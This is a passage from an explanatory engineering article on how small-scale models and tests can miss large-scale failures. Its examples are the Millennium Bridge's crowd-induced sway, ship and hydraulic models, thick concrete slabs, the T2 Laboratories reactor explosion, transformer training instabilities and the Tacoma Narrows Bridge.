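The engineers could calculate how much damping the bridge needed without knowing exactly why walkers push in time with the deck. But the cause matters for other bridges because it determines which frequencies are dangerous.

Strogatz and colleagues proposed that many pedestrians spontaneously fell into step with the bridge and so amplified its movement. They describe the bridge as one mode that all the walkers push, and give each walker an equation for the timing of their steps. With $s$ for a walker's sensitivity to the deck's movement, the equations are:

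$$Mx''+Cx'+Kx=G\sum_i\sin\theta_i,\qquad \theta_i'=\omega_i+sA\sin(\psi-\theta_i+\alpha)$$

$G$ is the largest sideways force from one person, about 30 newtons. The angle $\theta_i$ is how far walker $i$ is through the cycle of left and right steps, and $\omega_i$ is that person's natural pace. $A$ and $\psi$ are the size and timing of the bridge's sway, and $\alpha$ is a fixed lag. On a still deck $A$ is zero, so everybody walks at their own pace and the pushes roughly cancel. Once the deck moves, each walker speeds up or slows down a little towards its rhythm. Walkers whose natural pace is close enough to that rhythm fall into step with the deck and add energy to the sway, while the others drift in and out of time and on average add none.

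In this model the bridge becomes unstable at

$$N_c=\frac{4\zeta}{\pi}\,\frac{K}{G\,s\,P(\Omega_0)}$$

where $P(\Omega_0)$ is the density of walkers whose natural pace matches the bridge's frequency $\Omega_0$. A crowd with a wide mixture of paces has fewer such people, so its critical number is higher. If everybody had the same natural pace, Abdulrehem and Ott point out, the critical number would be zero.

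The model gives roughly the right size of sway, and the sway builds up over tens of seconds, as it did on the bridge. It also gives a force nearly proportional to the deck's velocity, as Arup had measured. The model's correct critical number is less persuasive, because Strogatz and colleagues chose $s$ to fit the crowd test. They call the equation for walkers "much more tentative" than the one for the bridge and suggest testing it on people walking one at a time on a vibrating platform.

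The Nobel prize-winning physicist Brian Josephson had rejected this kind of explanation four days after the bridge opened. He compared the pedestrians to several people standing up at once in a small boat, who make the rocking worse as they try to keep their balance. Macdonald (2009), in *Lateral excitation of bridges by balancing pedestrians*, turned this idea into a mechanical model. He treated a walker as an inverted pendulum, a body balanced on a leg, which keeps its balance most effectively by adjusting where the next foot lands. He also noted that recent measurements on other bridges had found no evidence of people walking in step, at least when the swaying began.

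Belykh and colleagues explain how people who are out of step can still add energy to a bridge's sway. When two people walk along a bridge, one may put down the left foot just as the other puts down the right. The first person's foot is to the left of their body, so the leg pushes the deck left. The second person pushes equally hard to the right, and the forces cancel out. If the deck then moves slightly left, it carries both feet with it. The first person's leg leans further and pushes harder to the left, while the second person's leg becomes more upright and pushes less to the right. The remaining force points left, the way the deck is already moving, so it adds energy to the sway even though neither person has changed the timing of their steps.

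Averaged over many steps and many people, this gives a formula for the damping of a bridge with $N$ walkers:

$$c_T=c_0+N\sigma$$

The critical number of walkers is $-c_0/\sigma$, where $c_0$ is the damping coefficient of the empty bridge and $\sigma$ is the average contribution of one walker to the damping, which is usually negative. This contribution has three parts: the direct change in the sideways push, the effect of changes in the timing of the sideways movement, and the effect of changes in how people walk forwards. In all of the simulations by Belykh and colleagues, the direct change did most to trigger the swaying. The formula has the same form as Arup's, and Arup's measurements correspond to a $\sigma$ of about −150 newton-seconds per metre when people spread out evenly.

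Belykh and colleagues simulated a bridge similar to the north span to see whether walkers fell into step before or after it became unstable. They added walkers one at a time, every 10 or 20 seconds, up to 275, and ran the simulation with three models of how people time their steps.

| How the simulated walkers time their steps | What happened |
|---|---|
| At fixed intervals, whatever the deck does | The sway began when $c_T$ fell below zero and grew without limit. Nobody could fall into step. |
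| With small changes when the deck alters the width of a step | The sway began when $c_T$ fell below zero. Some coordination followed, and the sway levelled off. |
| Entirely by the sideways movement of the body, which makes falling into step easy | The sway began when $c_T$ fell below zero. The walkers then became more coordinated with the bridge, and the sway levelled off. |

The simulated walkers with fixed timing could not fall into step, but they still made the bridge unstable. Those who fell into step most easily did so only after the sway had begun. If the simulated walkers resemble real ones, this is good evidence that the swaying can start without people walking in step.

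The group had earlier partly accepted the other explanation. Belykh, Jeter and Belykh concluded in 2017 that people had to lock into step for the bridge to sway as far as it did, although they thought it might be an oversimplification to say that this started the movement. The 2021 paper attributes the difference to how the group ran its simulations. The earlier ones placed a fixed crowd on the bridge and let the motion settle, whereas the later ones added people one by one, which showed whether the swaying or the locking into step came first. Allan McRobie, a co-author of the 2021 paper, had also co-written the 2005 paper by Strogatz and colleagues.

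The newer account still has weaknesses. A walker's contribution depends on how they choose where to put their feet. In the simulation with fixed timing, people who judged their balance by their speed relative to the moving deck took energy out of the bridge, while those who judged it by their speed relative to the ground put energy in. Belykh and colleagues cite a virtual-reality experiment that gives some support to the second possibility, but they call the evidence limited. Laboratory treadmill tests have also confirmed that a walker can reduce a bridge's sway at certain combinations of pace and frequency. Henk Nijmeijer of Eindhoven University of Technology told Physics World that inverted-pendulum models leave out pedestrians' forward motion. The third part of $\sigma$ partly accounts for this.

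All of these models also assume that people affect one another only through the deck, which is doubtful in a packed crowd. Gu and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that dense crowds standing on solid ground in Pamplona oscillate. Belykh and colleagues list contact between pedestrians in dense crowds among the effects they have yet to include.

For a designer, the difference matters mainly for bridges with low frequencies. A bridge at 0.4 Hz needs no protection if people must walk in step with it to make it sway, because hardly anyone would walk that slowly, but it does need protection if people who are out of step also reduce the damping. The behaviour of the Millennium Bridge's centre span at 0.49 Hz favours the second view. In the simulations, the critical number of walkers was lowest when the bridge's frequency was 1.1 to 1.3 times theirs, rather than when the two matched.

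### Evidence from other bridges

Measurements on the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol support the same conclusion. Crowds returning from an annual balloon festival had made the bridge sway before, so the trust that runs it asked Macdonald to fit accelerometers in time for the next festival. In 2003 the accelerometers recorded two sideways modes swaying at once, at 0.53 and 0.77 Hz. Neither matched the average walking pace, and people cannot step in time with two frequencies at once. The trust now closes the bridge at the festival's peak times.

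Belykh and colleagues found reports of about 30 bridges that crowds had made sway sideways. On the Toda Park Bridge in Japan, researchers estimated from video that at most 20 per cent of the pedestrians were in step. On another Japanese bridge, in Maple Valley, accelerometers worn at the waist showed some pedestrians matching the bridge's frequency, though they fell in and out of time with it. Many of the other bridges are listed as having "no evidence" of walking in step. This is weaker evidence that people were out of step than it may seem, since an observer who never recorded footsteps could not have detected whether they matched. Film of the Millennium Bridge's opening day shows heads and shoulders rocking together, but that doesn't establish that people were walking in step, because they can sway with a deck while their feet land at different times.

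The Pedro e Inês footbridge in Portugal clearly shows the threshold. Its sideways acceleration reached 0.2 m/s² with 73 people on it and 1.2 m/s² with 145, so roughly twice the crowd produced six times the acceleration.

Several of these events happened well before 2000. A German footbridge had swayed under 300 to 400 people by 1972. A 1975 film shows the Auckland Harbour Bridge, a large road bridge in New Zealand, swaying at about 0.7 Hz under a crowd of demonstrators. A suspension bridge in Chester swayed in 1977 when it filled with spectators at a rowing regatta. The 1993 report on Toda Park describes a sway of more than 10 mm at 0.9 Hz, with up to 2,000 people on the bridge at 2.1 per square metre. In 1999 a new footbridge in Paris also began to sway once its movement had passed a certain size.

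The Arup engineers say that these cases were not widely published, so practising bridge engineers did not know about them. Ignoring sideways forces also seemed reasonable, because a walker's sideways push is about a tenth of the vertical one, and engineers assumed that the pushes of people who were out of step would cancel out, as they do on a deck that stays still. Comparing the Millennium Bridge with existing footbridges would not have helped, because its frequencies were similar to theirs, and Roberts reports that its dynamic behaviour did not differ much from that of footbridges of similar span. Many of those bridges could have swayed in the same way, but had never carried enough people for their mass and damping.

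Belykh, Jeter and Belykh noted in 2017 that the American guide for pedestrian bridges set a minimum sideways frequency of 1.3 Hz, with exceptions, but still did not explain how to calculate the effect of a crowd.

### Adding dampers and testing them with a crowd

Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues conclude in *The London Millennium Footbridge* (2001) that enough people could cause the same swaying on any bridge with a sideways frequency below about 1.3 Hz. One possible repair was therefore to stiffen the bridge until all its sideways frequencies were above that limit. For the centre span, this would have meant nearly tripling the frequency. Frequency rises with the square root of stiffness, so the span would have had to be about nine times as stiff, or more than ten times once the weight of the extra steel was included. Ordinary bracing of the deck would have added only a few per cent.

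Arup chose to add damping instead, and first had to decide how large a crowd to plan for. The tests had shown that above about 1.8 people per square metre the total force falls, because people no longer have room to walk properly. Arup designed for 2 people per square metre. On the centre span that is 1,152 people. If the modal mass is about half the span's 288 tonnes, as it would be for a simple arc, the formula gives the damping they require:

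$$\zeta=\frac{N\mu k}{4\pi fM}=\frac{1152\times0.5\times300}{4\pi\times0.49\times144{,}000}\approx0.19$$

Arup's more detailed analysis gave a figure of over 20 per cent of critical damping, many times what a steel footbridge has on its own. Because designing for a larger crowd costs more, Low and Burnton advise engineers to agree the crowd size with the client. One cycle bridge in Amsterdam was designed for 0.5 people per square metre because few pedestrians were likely. Low and Burnton suggest that a designer can start with a low figure and leave room for more dampers in case a full-scale trial shows they are needed.

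Most of the new damping on the Millennium Bridge came from 37 viscous dampers, which force fluid through a narrow passage, like the shock absorbers on a car. Steel frames under the deck carry the movement of each 16 m length of deck to a damper. Other dampers connect the deck to the piers and the ground, where they work more efficiently. Arup saw no sign that walkers could cause a similar vertical instability, but other researchers believed they had seen signs of it. As a precaution, the engineers also fitted tuned mass dampers, which are weights on springs that absorb vibration at a chosen frequency.

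The engineers tested part of the damping system before installing all of it. Bridge Design & Engineering's *Three hundred test Millennium Bridge solution* (2000) reports that 300 Arup employees walked on the bridge on 19 December 2000, after tests with a mechanical shaker had shown the predicted amount of damping. Unlike the shaker, the crowd could push in response to the deck's movement. Dallard and colleagues found that the dampers performed as predicted.

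After installing all the dampers, AISC reports, the engineers tested the bridge with groups of up to 2,000 people, as many as had been on it at once on the opening day. Spread over the whole deck, that is 1.5 people per square metre, which matches the load that had caused the swaying but is below the 2 people per square metre used in the design. The bridge reopened in 2002. The critical number stays at its higher value only if the dampers keep working, and *Dynamics of Civil Structures, Volume 2* reports on inspections after seven and eleven years. Engineers removed three of the dampers for testing, found no sign of wear or lost fluid, and put them back in January 2013.

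## Making a small model behave like the full-size structure

Arup's engineers could measure the walkers' force because the Millennium Bridge already existed. Before construction, engineers often have only a scale model, and even one with the right shape can mislead them because it is too strong for its weight. As with the wooden shelf, weight grows with the cube of length but strength only with the square. Galileo made this argument in *Two New Sciences* (1638). He thought a small dog could probably carry two or three dogs of its own size, but a horse could not carry even one other horse.

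By the same argument, a 1:100 model of a bridge in the same materials has only a hundredth of the stress from its own weight. An engineer can make up the difference by hanging weights on the model, or by spinning it in a centrifuge until it weighs 100 times as much. Heller (2011), in *Scale effects in physical hydraulic engineering models*, notes that engineers already use centrifuges for models of landslides and foundations. Both methods restore the ratio between the stress from the structure's own weight and the strength of its material:

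$$\frac{\rho g L}{S}$$

Here $\rho$ is density, $g$ is gravity, $L$ is length and $S$ is strength. The units cancel, so the ratio is a plain number. A larger $g$ in the centrifuge makes up for the smaller $L$.

### Ratios that have to match

A model predicts the full-size structure exactly if it meets three conditions, together called similitude. Geometric similarity means every length in the model is shorter by the same factor, $\lambda$. Kinematic similarity means the model moves in the same pattern as the full-size structure, with one ratio for all speeds and another for all times. Dynamic similarity means the forces in the model have the same proportions to one another as those in the full-size structure.

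Dimensional analysis shows which proportions matter. Suppose the drag $R$ on a ship depends on its length $L$, its speed $V$, gravity $g$, and the density $\rho$ and viscosity $\nu$ of the water (viscosity is a fluid's resistance to flowing). Those are six quantities, in three basic units: length, mass and time. A theorem that Edgar Buckingham published in 1914 reduces them to $6-3=3$ dimensionless numbers:

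$$\frac{R}{\rho L^2V^2}=f\!\left(\frac{V}{\sqrt{gL}},\;\frac{VL}{\nu}\right)$$

The engineer does not need to know the function $f$, because it is the same for the model and the ship. If both numbers on the right match, the number on the left matches too, and the engineer can calculate the ship's drag from the model's.

The theorem works only if the list of quantities is complete. For the Millennium Bridge, one important number is the ratio of the power walkers supply to the power damping removes. A model with the right shape, mass, stiffness and damping would still have left out this ratio unless its designers already knew that people push in time with a moving deck.

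Heller discusses five such numbers for models in water. In the table, $\sigma$ is surface tension, $E$ is material stiffness and $p$ is pressure.

| Number | What it compares | What can go wrong in a small model that does not match it |
|---|---|---|
| Froude, $V/\sqrt{gL}$ | Inertia and gravity | Waves have the wrong size |
| Reynolds, $VL/\nu$ | Inertia and viscosity | Friction is too strong, and waves die out too soon |
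| Weber, $\rho V^2L/\sigma$ | Inertia and surface tension | Too little air mixes into the water |
| Cauchy, $\rho V^2/E$ | Inertia and elasticity | The structure is too stiff |
| Euler, $p/(\rho V^2)$ | Pressure and inertia | Vapour bubbles do not form where they should |

### A ship model at 1:25

Gravity flattens the waves a ship makes, so a model has to match the ship's Froude number, $V/\sqrt{gL}$. If the ship is $\lambda$ times as long as the model and travels at speed $V$, the model has to run at $V/\sqrt{\lambda}$. At a scale of 1:25, that is one fifth of the ship's speed. The Reynolds number is proportional to speed times length in water of the same viscosity, so the model's is 125 times too small.

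| | Ship | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 125 m | 5 m |
| Speed | 10 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Froude number | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Reynolds number | 1.25 billion | 10 million |

To match the Reynolds number instead, the model would have to travel at 250 m/s, and its Froude number would then be 125 times too large. Matching both would require a liquid 125 times less viscous than water, and no ordinary liquid comes close.

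In the nineteenth century, the English engineer William Froude worked around this by dividing the drag into friction and a remainder, which comes mostly from making waves. The remainder depends on the Froude number, which the model matches. Friction depends on the Reynolds number, which the model does not match, so Froude calculated friction separately from tests on towed flat planks.

Suppose the 5 m model has 4.5 square metres of hull under water, and its total drag is 40 newtons. Friction is $\tfrac12\rho V^2A\,C_F$, where $A$ is the wetted area. A formula that towing tanks adopted in 1957 gives the coefficient:

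$$C_F=\frac{0.075}{(\log_{10}Re-2)^2}$$

For the model, $C_F$ is 0.0030 and friction accounts for 27 of the 40 newtons of drag, which leaves 13 newtons for the waves. At equal Froude number, wave drag grows as $\lambda^3$, or 15,625 times, so the ship's wave drag is about 203 kN. The ship's $C_F$ is 0.0015, which gives 209 kN of friction and a total drag of 412 kN. Multiplying the model's entire 40 newtons by 15,625 would give 625 kN, about 50 per cent too much.

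This correction works because engineers know how friction changes with the Reynolds number. It becomes unreliable if the flow is smooth along the model hull but turbulent along the ship, since the formula assumes turbulence. Heller describes model hulls with rough elements that bring the flow closer to that of the real ship. The method also assumes that friction and waves do not affect each other, which is a poor assumption where the flow separates from the stern.

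No correction can account for an effect that never occurred in the model, such as cavitation. When water moves fast enough past a propeller or through a turbine, the pressure can fall so low that vapour bubbles form. These bubbles don't form in an ordinary Froude model because the surrounding air pressure is far too high in proportion. Heller explains that engineers need a cavitation tunnel, which scales the pressure as well.

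### How far to trust a small hydraulic model

Every smaller model that uses the same fluid gets some force ratios wrong, so engineers have to judge whether the resulting errors are small enough to ignore. These errors generally grow as the model shrinks, but Heller warns against judging a model by its scale alone. A half-size model of a river 10 m wide would reproduce the flow quite well, but in laboratory experiments on waves from landslides, halving the size of an already small model visibly changed how much air entered the water.

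A model can also be reliable for the amount of water passing over a dam but wrong about how much air the water contains. Engineers built a 1:30 model of the overflow channel of the Gebidem Dam in Switzerland. The flow looked similar at full size, but the falling water took in a very different amount of air because surface tension was too strong in the model. *Two-phase air-water flows*, a review of such models, reports that small Froude models systematically underestimate how much air enters the water.

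Heller adds that small models usually show a weaker effect than the full-size structure, because viscosity and surface tension have more influence at small scale and act like extra damping. Waves in the model are proportionally lower and carry less sand. It is therefore dangerous to rely on an uncorrected model for the height of a wave that might go over a sea wall, because the estimate will be too low. The error is at least cautious for a ship's drag, which the extra friction makes too high.

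Engineers have also made the mistake of building the model from the same material as the real structure. At equal Froude number, the model's material should be $\lambda$ times less stiff than the real one, so using the same material makes the model $\lambda$ times too stiff. Heller writes that this mistake was partly responsible for the failure of the breakwater at Sines in Portugal.

When engineers can't calculate how large the errors are, they can build the same model in at least three sizes and compare the results as dimensionless numbers. If the results agree, size probably makes little difference over that range. Heller and colleagues did this with landslide waves in channels 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 m deep. The main wave at 0.2 m matched the one at 0.4 m, but at 0.1 m it was too small. From seven such series, they concluded that the error in the largest wave stays below 2 per cent if the water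 is at least 0.2 m deep. The method takes a lot of work, and even the largest model may be too small to produce accurate results.

Real events provide a better check where records exist. In 1958 a landslide at Lituya Bay in Alaska sent a wave up the opposite shore that destroyed the forest to a height of 524 m. A 1:675 scale model, with water only 0.18 m deep, reproduced that height satisfactorily. Its depth was close to what the comparison of sizes had shown to be sufficient. *Self-similarity and Reynolds number invariance in Froude modelling* (2016) collects similar limits for many kinds of flow. Beyond these limits, a mismatch in the Reynolds number no longer matters much.

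Engineers sometimes go below such limits to save money, knowing that the small model's results will need correcting. According to Heller, the cost of experiments rises roughly with the cube of the model's size, so a model half as large costs about an eighth as much.

### A concrete slab four metres thick

Matching the shape and the material is not enough for concrete either, even though no water is involved. *Shear behaviour of thick slabs* (Collins, Quach and Bentz, 2020) reports the result of a test for which the University of Toronto invited engineers, in 2015, to predict the load at which a very thick slab would break. The specimen, a 250 mm wide strip of a slab 4 m thick, spanned 19 m and weighed 48 tonnes. One part had no stirrups, the vertical steel bars that strengthen a beam against shear. Shear is the force that makes one part of the beam slide past the next. Designers of thick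 foundations traditionally leave stirrups out to make construction easier.

That part failed at 685 kN. The 2014 American building code predicted 2,615 kN, nearly four times as much, while the Canadian code predicted 675 kN. Half of the 66 competition entries were between 1.5 and 5.5 times too high.

The researchers also tested a beam 300 mm deep, made with concrete from one of the same trucks. It had the same span-to-depth ratio as the large slab and nearly the same proportion of steel, but it failed at about 2.8 times the stress. An engineer who tested only the small beam and assumed the slab would fail at the same stress would have greatly overestimated the slab's strength.

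Collins and colleagues explain that the committee behind the American shear formula used a large collection of tests, but the average depth of the beams was only 340 mm. The formula was fairly accurate for the sizes people had tested. Even now, only 4 per cent of shear tests are on members more than a metre deep.

Collins and colleagues attribute the weakness of thick slabs to wider cracks. If one slab is twice as thick as another, its cracks near mid-depth are about twice as far apart and about twice as wide for the same stretching of the steel. Stones in the concrete stick out from the faces of a crack and stop the faces sliding past each other. Both Toronto specimens had stones of up to 14 mm, but just before failure the widest crack was 0.2 mm in the beam and 0.9 mm in the slab, so the stones had less grip across the slab's crack. To keep crack width and stone size in proportion, the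 small beam would have needed smaller stones.

The engineer Zdeněk Bažant explains the effect through energy instead. When a crack lengthens, it releases energy from the stretched concrete beside it. In beams of the same shape, the width of the zone that releases energy grows with the depth $D$, while the cracked band at the tip keeps a width $h$ that depends mainly on the size of the stones. In simplified form, a crack advances when the energy released equals the energy $G$ needed to create more crack:

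$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2E}\,(kD+h)=G \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma=\frac{\sigma_0}{\sqrt{1+D/D_0}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the stress at failure, $E$ is the stiffness of the concrete, $k$ depends on the beam's shape, $\sigma_0=\sqrt{2EG/h}$ and $D_0=h/k$. Size hardly affects the strength of beams much shallower than $D_0$, but for beams much deeper than $D_0$, strength falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth. Bažant describes this as a change from nearly plastic failure, in which the material yields gradually, to brittle failure.

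*Fracture Mechanics of Concrete Structures* reports that the release of energy weakens large concrete structures much more than the statistical effect proposed by an older theory. In that theory, a large structure is weaker because, like a larger number of copies, it has more places where a weak spot could be. Testing more small beams would therefore not have revealed the problem, since none of them releases as much energy as a deep one.

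Testing beams of different small sizes could have revealed it. The Toronto laboratory has tested beams over a wide range of depths, and the table shows eight without stirrups. The size-effect law in the third column uses only the three shallowest beams, which give $\sigma_0=1.31$ MPa and $D_0=560$ mm.

| Depth to the steel | Measured stress at failure (MPa) | Size-effect law (MPa) | 2014 American code (MPa) |
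|---|---|---|---|
| 110 mm | 1.22 | 1.20 | 1.0 |
| 225 mm | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.0 |
| 450 mm | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| 925 mm | 0.69 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| 1,400 mm (two beams) | 0.58 and 0.63 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| 1,890 mm | 0.46 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| 3,840 mm | 0.41 | 0.47 | 1.1 |

The law overestimates the strength of the deep beams by 11 to 37 per cent, and the beams differ slightly in concrete and steel, so it cannot replace a large test. But it gives fair warning about a slab 4 m thick from beams less than half a metre deep. The American code gave no warning, because it underestimated the strength of two of the same three beams and overestimated the third by only about 3 per cent.

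A thick slab without stirrups also gives little sign that it is about to fail. The Toronto specimen had bent by only about one two-thousandth of its span at its highest load. Adding a few stirrups largely removes the effect of size. The part of the slab with stirrups, which was also shorter, carried 2,161 kN. In 2019 the American code added a size effect for members without stirrups. Its prediction for the slab is now 394 kN, which is safe but well below the true strength.

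### From a one-litre reactor to an explosion

A chemical reactor faces a version of Galileo's problem, with heat in place of weight. The reaction produces heat throughout the volume, but the heat leaves through the walls. Suppose the reaction releases $q$ watts per cubic metre in a vessel of volume $V$ and wall area $A$, and each square metre of wall passes $U$ watts for each degree of difference in temperature. The temperature is steady when as much heat leaves as the reaction produces:

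$$qV=UA\,(T-T_0)\quad\Rightarrow\quad T-T_0=\frac{qV}{UA}$$

$T$ is the temperature of the mixture and $T_0$ that of the surroundings or the cooling water. For vessels of the same shape, $V/A$ grows in proportion to length. If the diameter doubles, each litre has half as much wall to lose heat through.

Most reactions also speed up as they get hotter, so $q$ rises with temperature. If the mixture becomes slightly too hot, by an amount $\theta$, then

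$$\rho c V\,\theta'=\left(V\frac{dq}{dT}-UA\right)\theta$$

where $\rho c$ is the heat needed to warm a cubic metre by one degree. In a small vessel the cooling term $UA$ is larger, so the bracket is negative and the extra heat dies away. Above a critical size the bracket is positive, and the mixture heats up faster and faster. Chemists call this a runaway reaction. It has the same mathematical form as the swaying bridge, where the walkers' force overcame the damping.

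T2 Laboratories, a small company in Florida, made a petrol additive by a reaction of this kind. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), one of its owners, a chemist, developed the process in about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor. The laboratory reactor sometimes needed heating but never cooling. The company then moved to a 2,450-gallon reactor (about 9,300 litres).

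A vessel of the same shape with 9,300 times the volume is about 21 times as long and as wide, so it has about 1/21 as much wall area per litre. If a reaction kept the one-litre vessel 5 °C above its surroundings, the same rate of reaction per litre would in principle keep the large one about 105 °C above them. In practice the reaction would speed up long before the vessel got that hot. The large reactor needed a cooling jacket, and the laboratory tests could not show how much cooling was enough.

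T2's first full-size batch produced unexpected heat in January 2004, and the company added cooling to the first step of the recipe. The fifth batch had a runaway reaction, and the tenth became hotter than expected. After the eleventh, the company told investors that production was a success. In 2005 it increased the batch size by a third, and the Chemical Safety Board found no record of any new analysis.

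On 19 December 2007, during batch 175, an operator reported a cooling problem. Ten minutes later the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the force of 1,400 pounds of TNT. Four people died and 32 were injured. The immediate cause was most likely a loss of cooling, for which the plant had no backup. The one-litre reactor had always run without cooling, but the full-size reactor was too large to do so safely.

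The laboratory tests also missed a second reaction, in which the sodium in the mixture reacts violently with the solvent above about 199 °C. The chemist reported that his tests had never gone above 193 °C. In production, the first step ran at about 177 °C, so a rise of about 22 °C was enough to start the second reaction.

Yet the investigators reproduced the explosion in a vessel much smaller than the chemist's. They used a 116 ml test cell that, like a large reactor, loses very little heat for its volume. Its lower heat-transfer coefficient, $U$, made up for its larger wall area per litre. At first they left the cell open to a larger container. Some of the liquid evaporated and cooled the rest, and the pressure peaked at less than 7 bar. When they sealed the cell, the pressure from the same recipe rose above 100 bar and burst it. The test matched the full-size accident only when the cell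 lost little heat and kept the vapour inside.

The Chemical Safety Board calculated from these results that probably no relief device set to open at 400 psi, as T2's was, could have saved the reactor once the second reaction had begun. If the device had opened at 75 psi, the liquid would probably have boiled off during the first reaction and carried the heat away. Finding this out took only about 50 grams of chemicals, and T2 could have commissioned such a test before building the plant. One of its design consultants had recommended a formal hazard study, but the investigators found no evidence that the company carried one out.

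Testing in a reactor of intermediate size does not solve the problem on its own. MFG Chemical, in Georgia, tested three batches of another product in a 30-gallon reactor before making it in a 4,000-gallon one. If the two reactors were the same shape, the larger would have about a fifth as much wall per litre. MFG had also changed the recipe. In 2004 the reaction in the first full batch ran away and released a toxic cloud that sent 154 people to hospital.

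### Small neural networks that fail like large ones

Developers of large neural networks have a similar difficulty, because the final training run is usually too expensive to repeat. During training, a program adjusts the network's numbers, called parameters, in many small steps to reduce its errors. The learning rate sets the size of these steps. In some large networks, the error suddenly jumps during training and may never come back down, even though smaller networks with the same design train smoothly.

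In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), Wortsman and colleagues reproduced two of these failures in small networks by raising the learning rate. A transformer, the usual design for language models, scores how much each word in a text matters to every other word. In some large models these attention scores had grown until training broke down. Small models did not have this problem at ordinary learning rates, but at higher rates their scores grew in the same way. The higher learning rate made up for the models' smaller size, as the centrifuge did. The remedies that had worked in large models also worked in the small ones, which is good evidence that the failures had the same cause.

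Wortsman and colleagues also found a mismatch between small and large models, similar to testing a scale model at the wrong Reynolds number. Training programs commonly divide each step by the typical size of the recent gradients (the signals that show how to change each parameter) plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Gradients get smaller as models grow, so a constant that is negligible in a small model can make the steps too short in a large one. Developers can predict this problem before training the largest model by measuring how the gradients shrink across several smaller ones.

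Later work showed that a new training method can bring back an old failure. In its 2025 report on Kimi K2, a language model with about a trillion parameters, the Chinese company Moonshot AI describes a medium-sized trial in which attention scores grew rapidly with an optimiser called Muon. The usual remedy did not suit the model's type of attention, so the developers shrank the parameters that produce the scores whenever the scores became too large. They report no sudden jumps in error during the full training run. They knew from earlier failures to watch attention scores, and the trial was large enough for the growth to appear.

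A small model can show a large-scale failure only if somebody knows which ratio to preserve. The T2 investigators used a smaller vessel than the company's chemist had, but they knew that heat loss mattered and chose their equipment accordingly. When nobody knows the ratio, testing several sizes can reveal that something changes with size, as it did for the concrete beams. It will not reveal a force that is missing at every size, such as the force of people walking when the tests include no people. A wind-tunnel model of a bridge can include the wind's response to a moving deck if the engineers let the model move.

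## Testing a model of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in wind

The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, opened on 1 July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November. Its main span of 2,800 ft (853 m) was the third longest in the world. The deck was 39 ft wide, only 1/72 of the span. The solid steel girders along its edges were 8 ft deep, or 1/350 of the span. In *The 30 year failure cycle*, Brady compares the bridge with the George Washington Bridge of 1931. Tacoma's deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington, and its ratio of length to width was more than twice as large.

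By the standards of the time, the designer, Leon Moisseiff, made no mistake. He used deflection theory, in which the cables provide much of a suspension bridge's stiffness, so the deck can be lighter. The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* explains that engineers who used this theory stiffened decks against traffic and regarded wind as a minor load. The historian David Billington found almost no recognition among them that wind could move a deck up and down.

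### What the models showed before the collapse

Workers noticed waves in the deck in the first week of May 1940, before the bridge opened. Engineers fitted hydraulic shock absorbers at the towers, but they had no noticeable effect. The state's Toll Bridge Authority then hired Bert Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, to test models in a wind tunnel. According to WSDOT, he and his students built a 1:200 model of the whole bridge and an 8 ft model of a section of the deck at 1:20 scale. A model of the whole bridge can bend and twist in the same modes as the real one. A section model is a short, rigid piece of deck, usually mounted on springs, and is large enough to reproduce the deck's shape in detail.

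Under certain conditions the model twisted, one edge rising as the other fell, whereas the real bridge had only moved up and down. Farquharson later told reporters that he and his colleagues had said such a motion on the real structure "would be the end of the bridge." He blamed the solid girders and proposed either cutting holes in them or covering them with curved steel to deflect the wind.

Defence research delayed the tests, which he finished on 2 November. On 7 November officials were drafting the contract for the deflectors. They expected useful protection against wind from the south within ten days and full protection within 45.

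That morning a strong wind blew straight against the side of the deck. Clark Eldridge, the state's bridge engineer, drove across at about 8:30 and found the deck's waves smaller than usual. The twisting began at 10:03, and at 11:02 a 600 ft length of roadway fell.

Small-scale tests revealed this failure. They cost $14,500, about 0.25% of the price of the bridge, but began after the deck was in place. The authority also kept the bridge open to traffic while it prepared the repair.

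### How a steady wind can make a deck twist

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge* derives the twisting from the equation for a vibrating structure. Let $\theta$ be the angle of the deck at some point far from the towers, and $F$ the twisting effect of the wind:

$$\theta''+b\,\theta'+\omega^2\theta=F$$

Here $b$ is the bridge's own damping and $\omega$ sets its natural frequency. The wind is steady, but the air flows differently around a tilted or moving deck, so $F$ depends on $\theta$ and $\theta'$. For small movements it is roughly $a_0\theta+a_1\theta'$. Moving those terms to the left gives

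$$\theta''+(b-a_1)\,\theta'+(\omega^2-a_0)\,\theta=0$$

The term with $a_0$ changes the frequency slightly. The term with $a_1$, which depends on the wind speed, determines whether the bridge is stable. In a light wind $a_1$ is negative, so the wind adds damping and steadies the deck. As the wind rises, $a_1$ passes through zero and begins to cancel the bridge's own damping. At the critical wind speed $a_1$ equals $b$, and the net damping is zero. Above that speed the net damping is negative, so any small twist grows. Engineers call this flutter, or torsional flutter when the deck only twists. Wind-tunnel tests soon after the collapse measured the change in damping directly. Green and Unruh report that the damping due to the wind turned negative at a critical speed and then fell roughly in a straight line as the wind speed increased.

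WSDOT's timeline allows a rough estimate of how negative the damping was on the day. The twist was small at 10:03 and enormous by 10:07, and at its worst the roadway tilted by up to 45 degrees. If the twist grew from 1 degree to 45 in those four minutes, it doubled about every 44 seconds, which corresponds to a damping ratio of −1.3 per cent. Kenneth Arkin, the authority's chairman, was watching through a surveyor's instrument and saw the twisting start more suddenly, so the damping may have been more negative than this.

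The equation does not explain why $a_1$ becomes positive. The engineer Allan Larsen proposed an answer, which Green and Unruh describe. When the deck passes through its level position with its upwind edge rising, a vortex (a whirl of air with low pressure inside) forms above that edge. The vortex drifts across the deck at about a quarter of the wind speed and pulls up the part of the deck beneath it.

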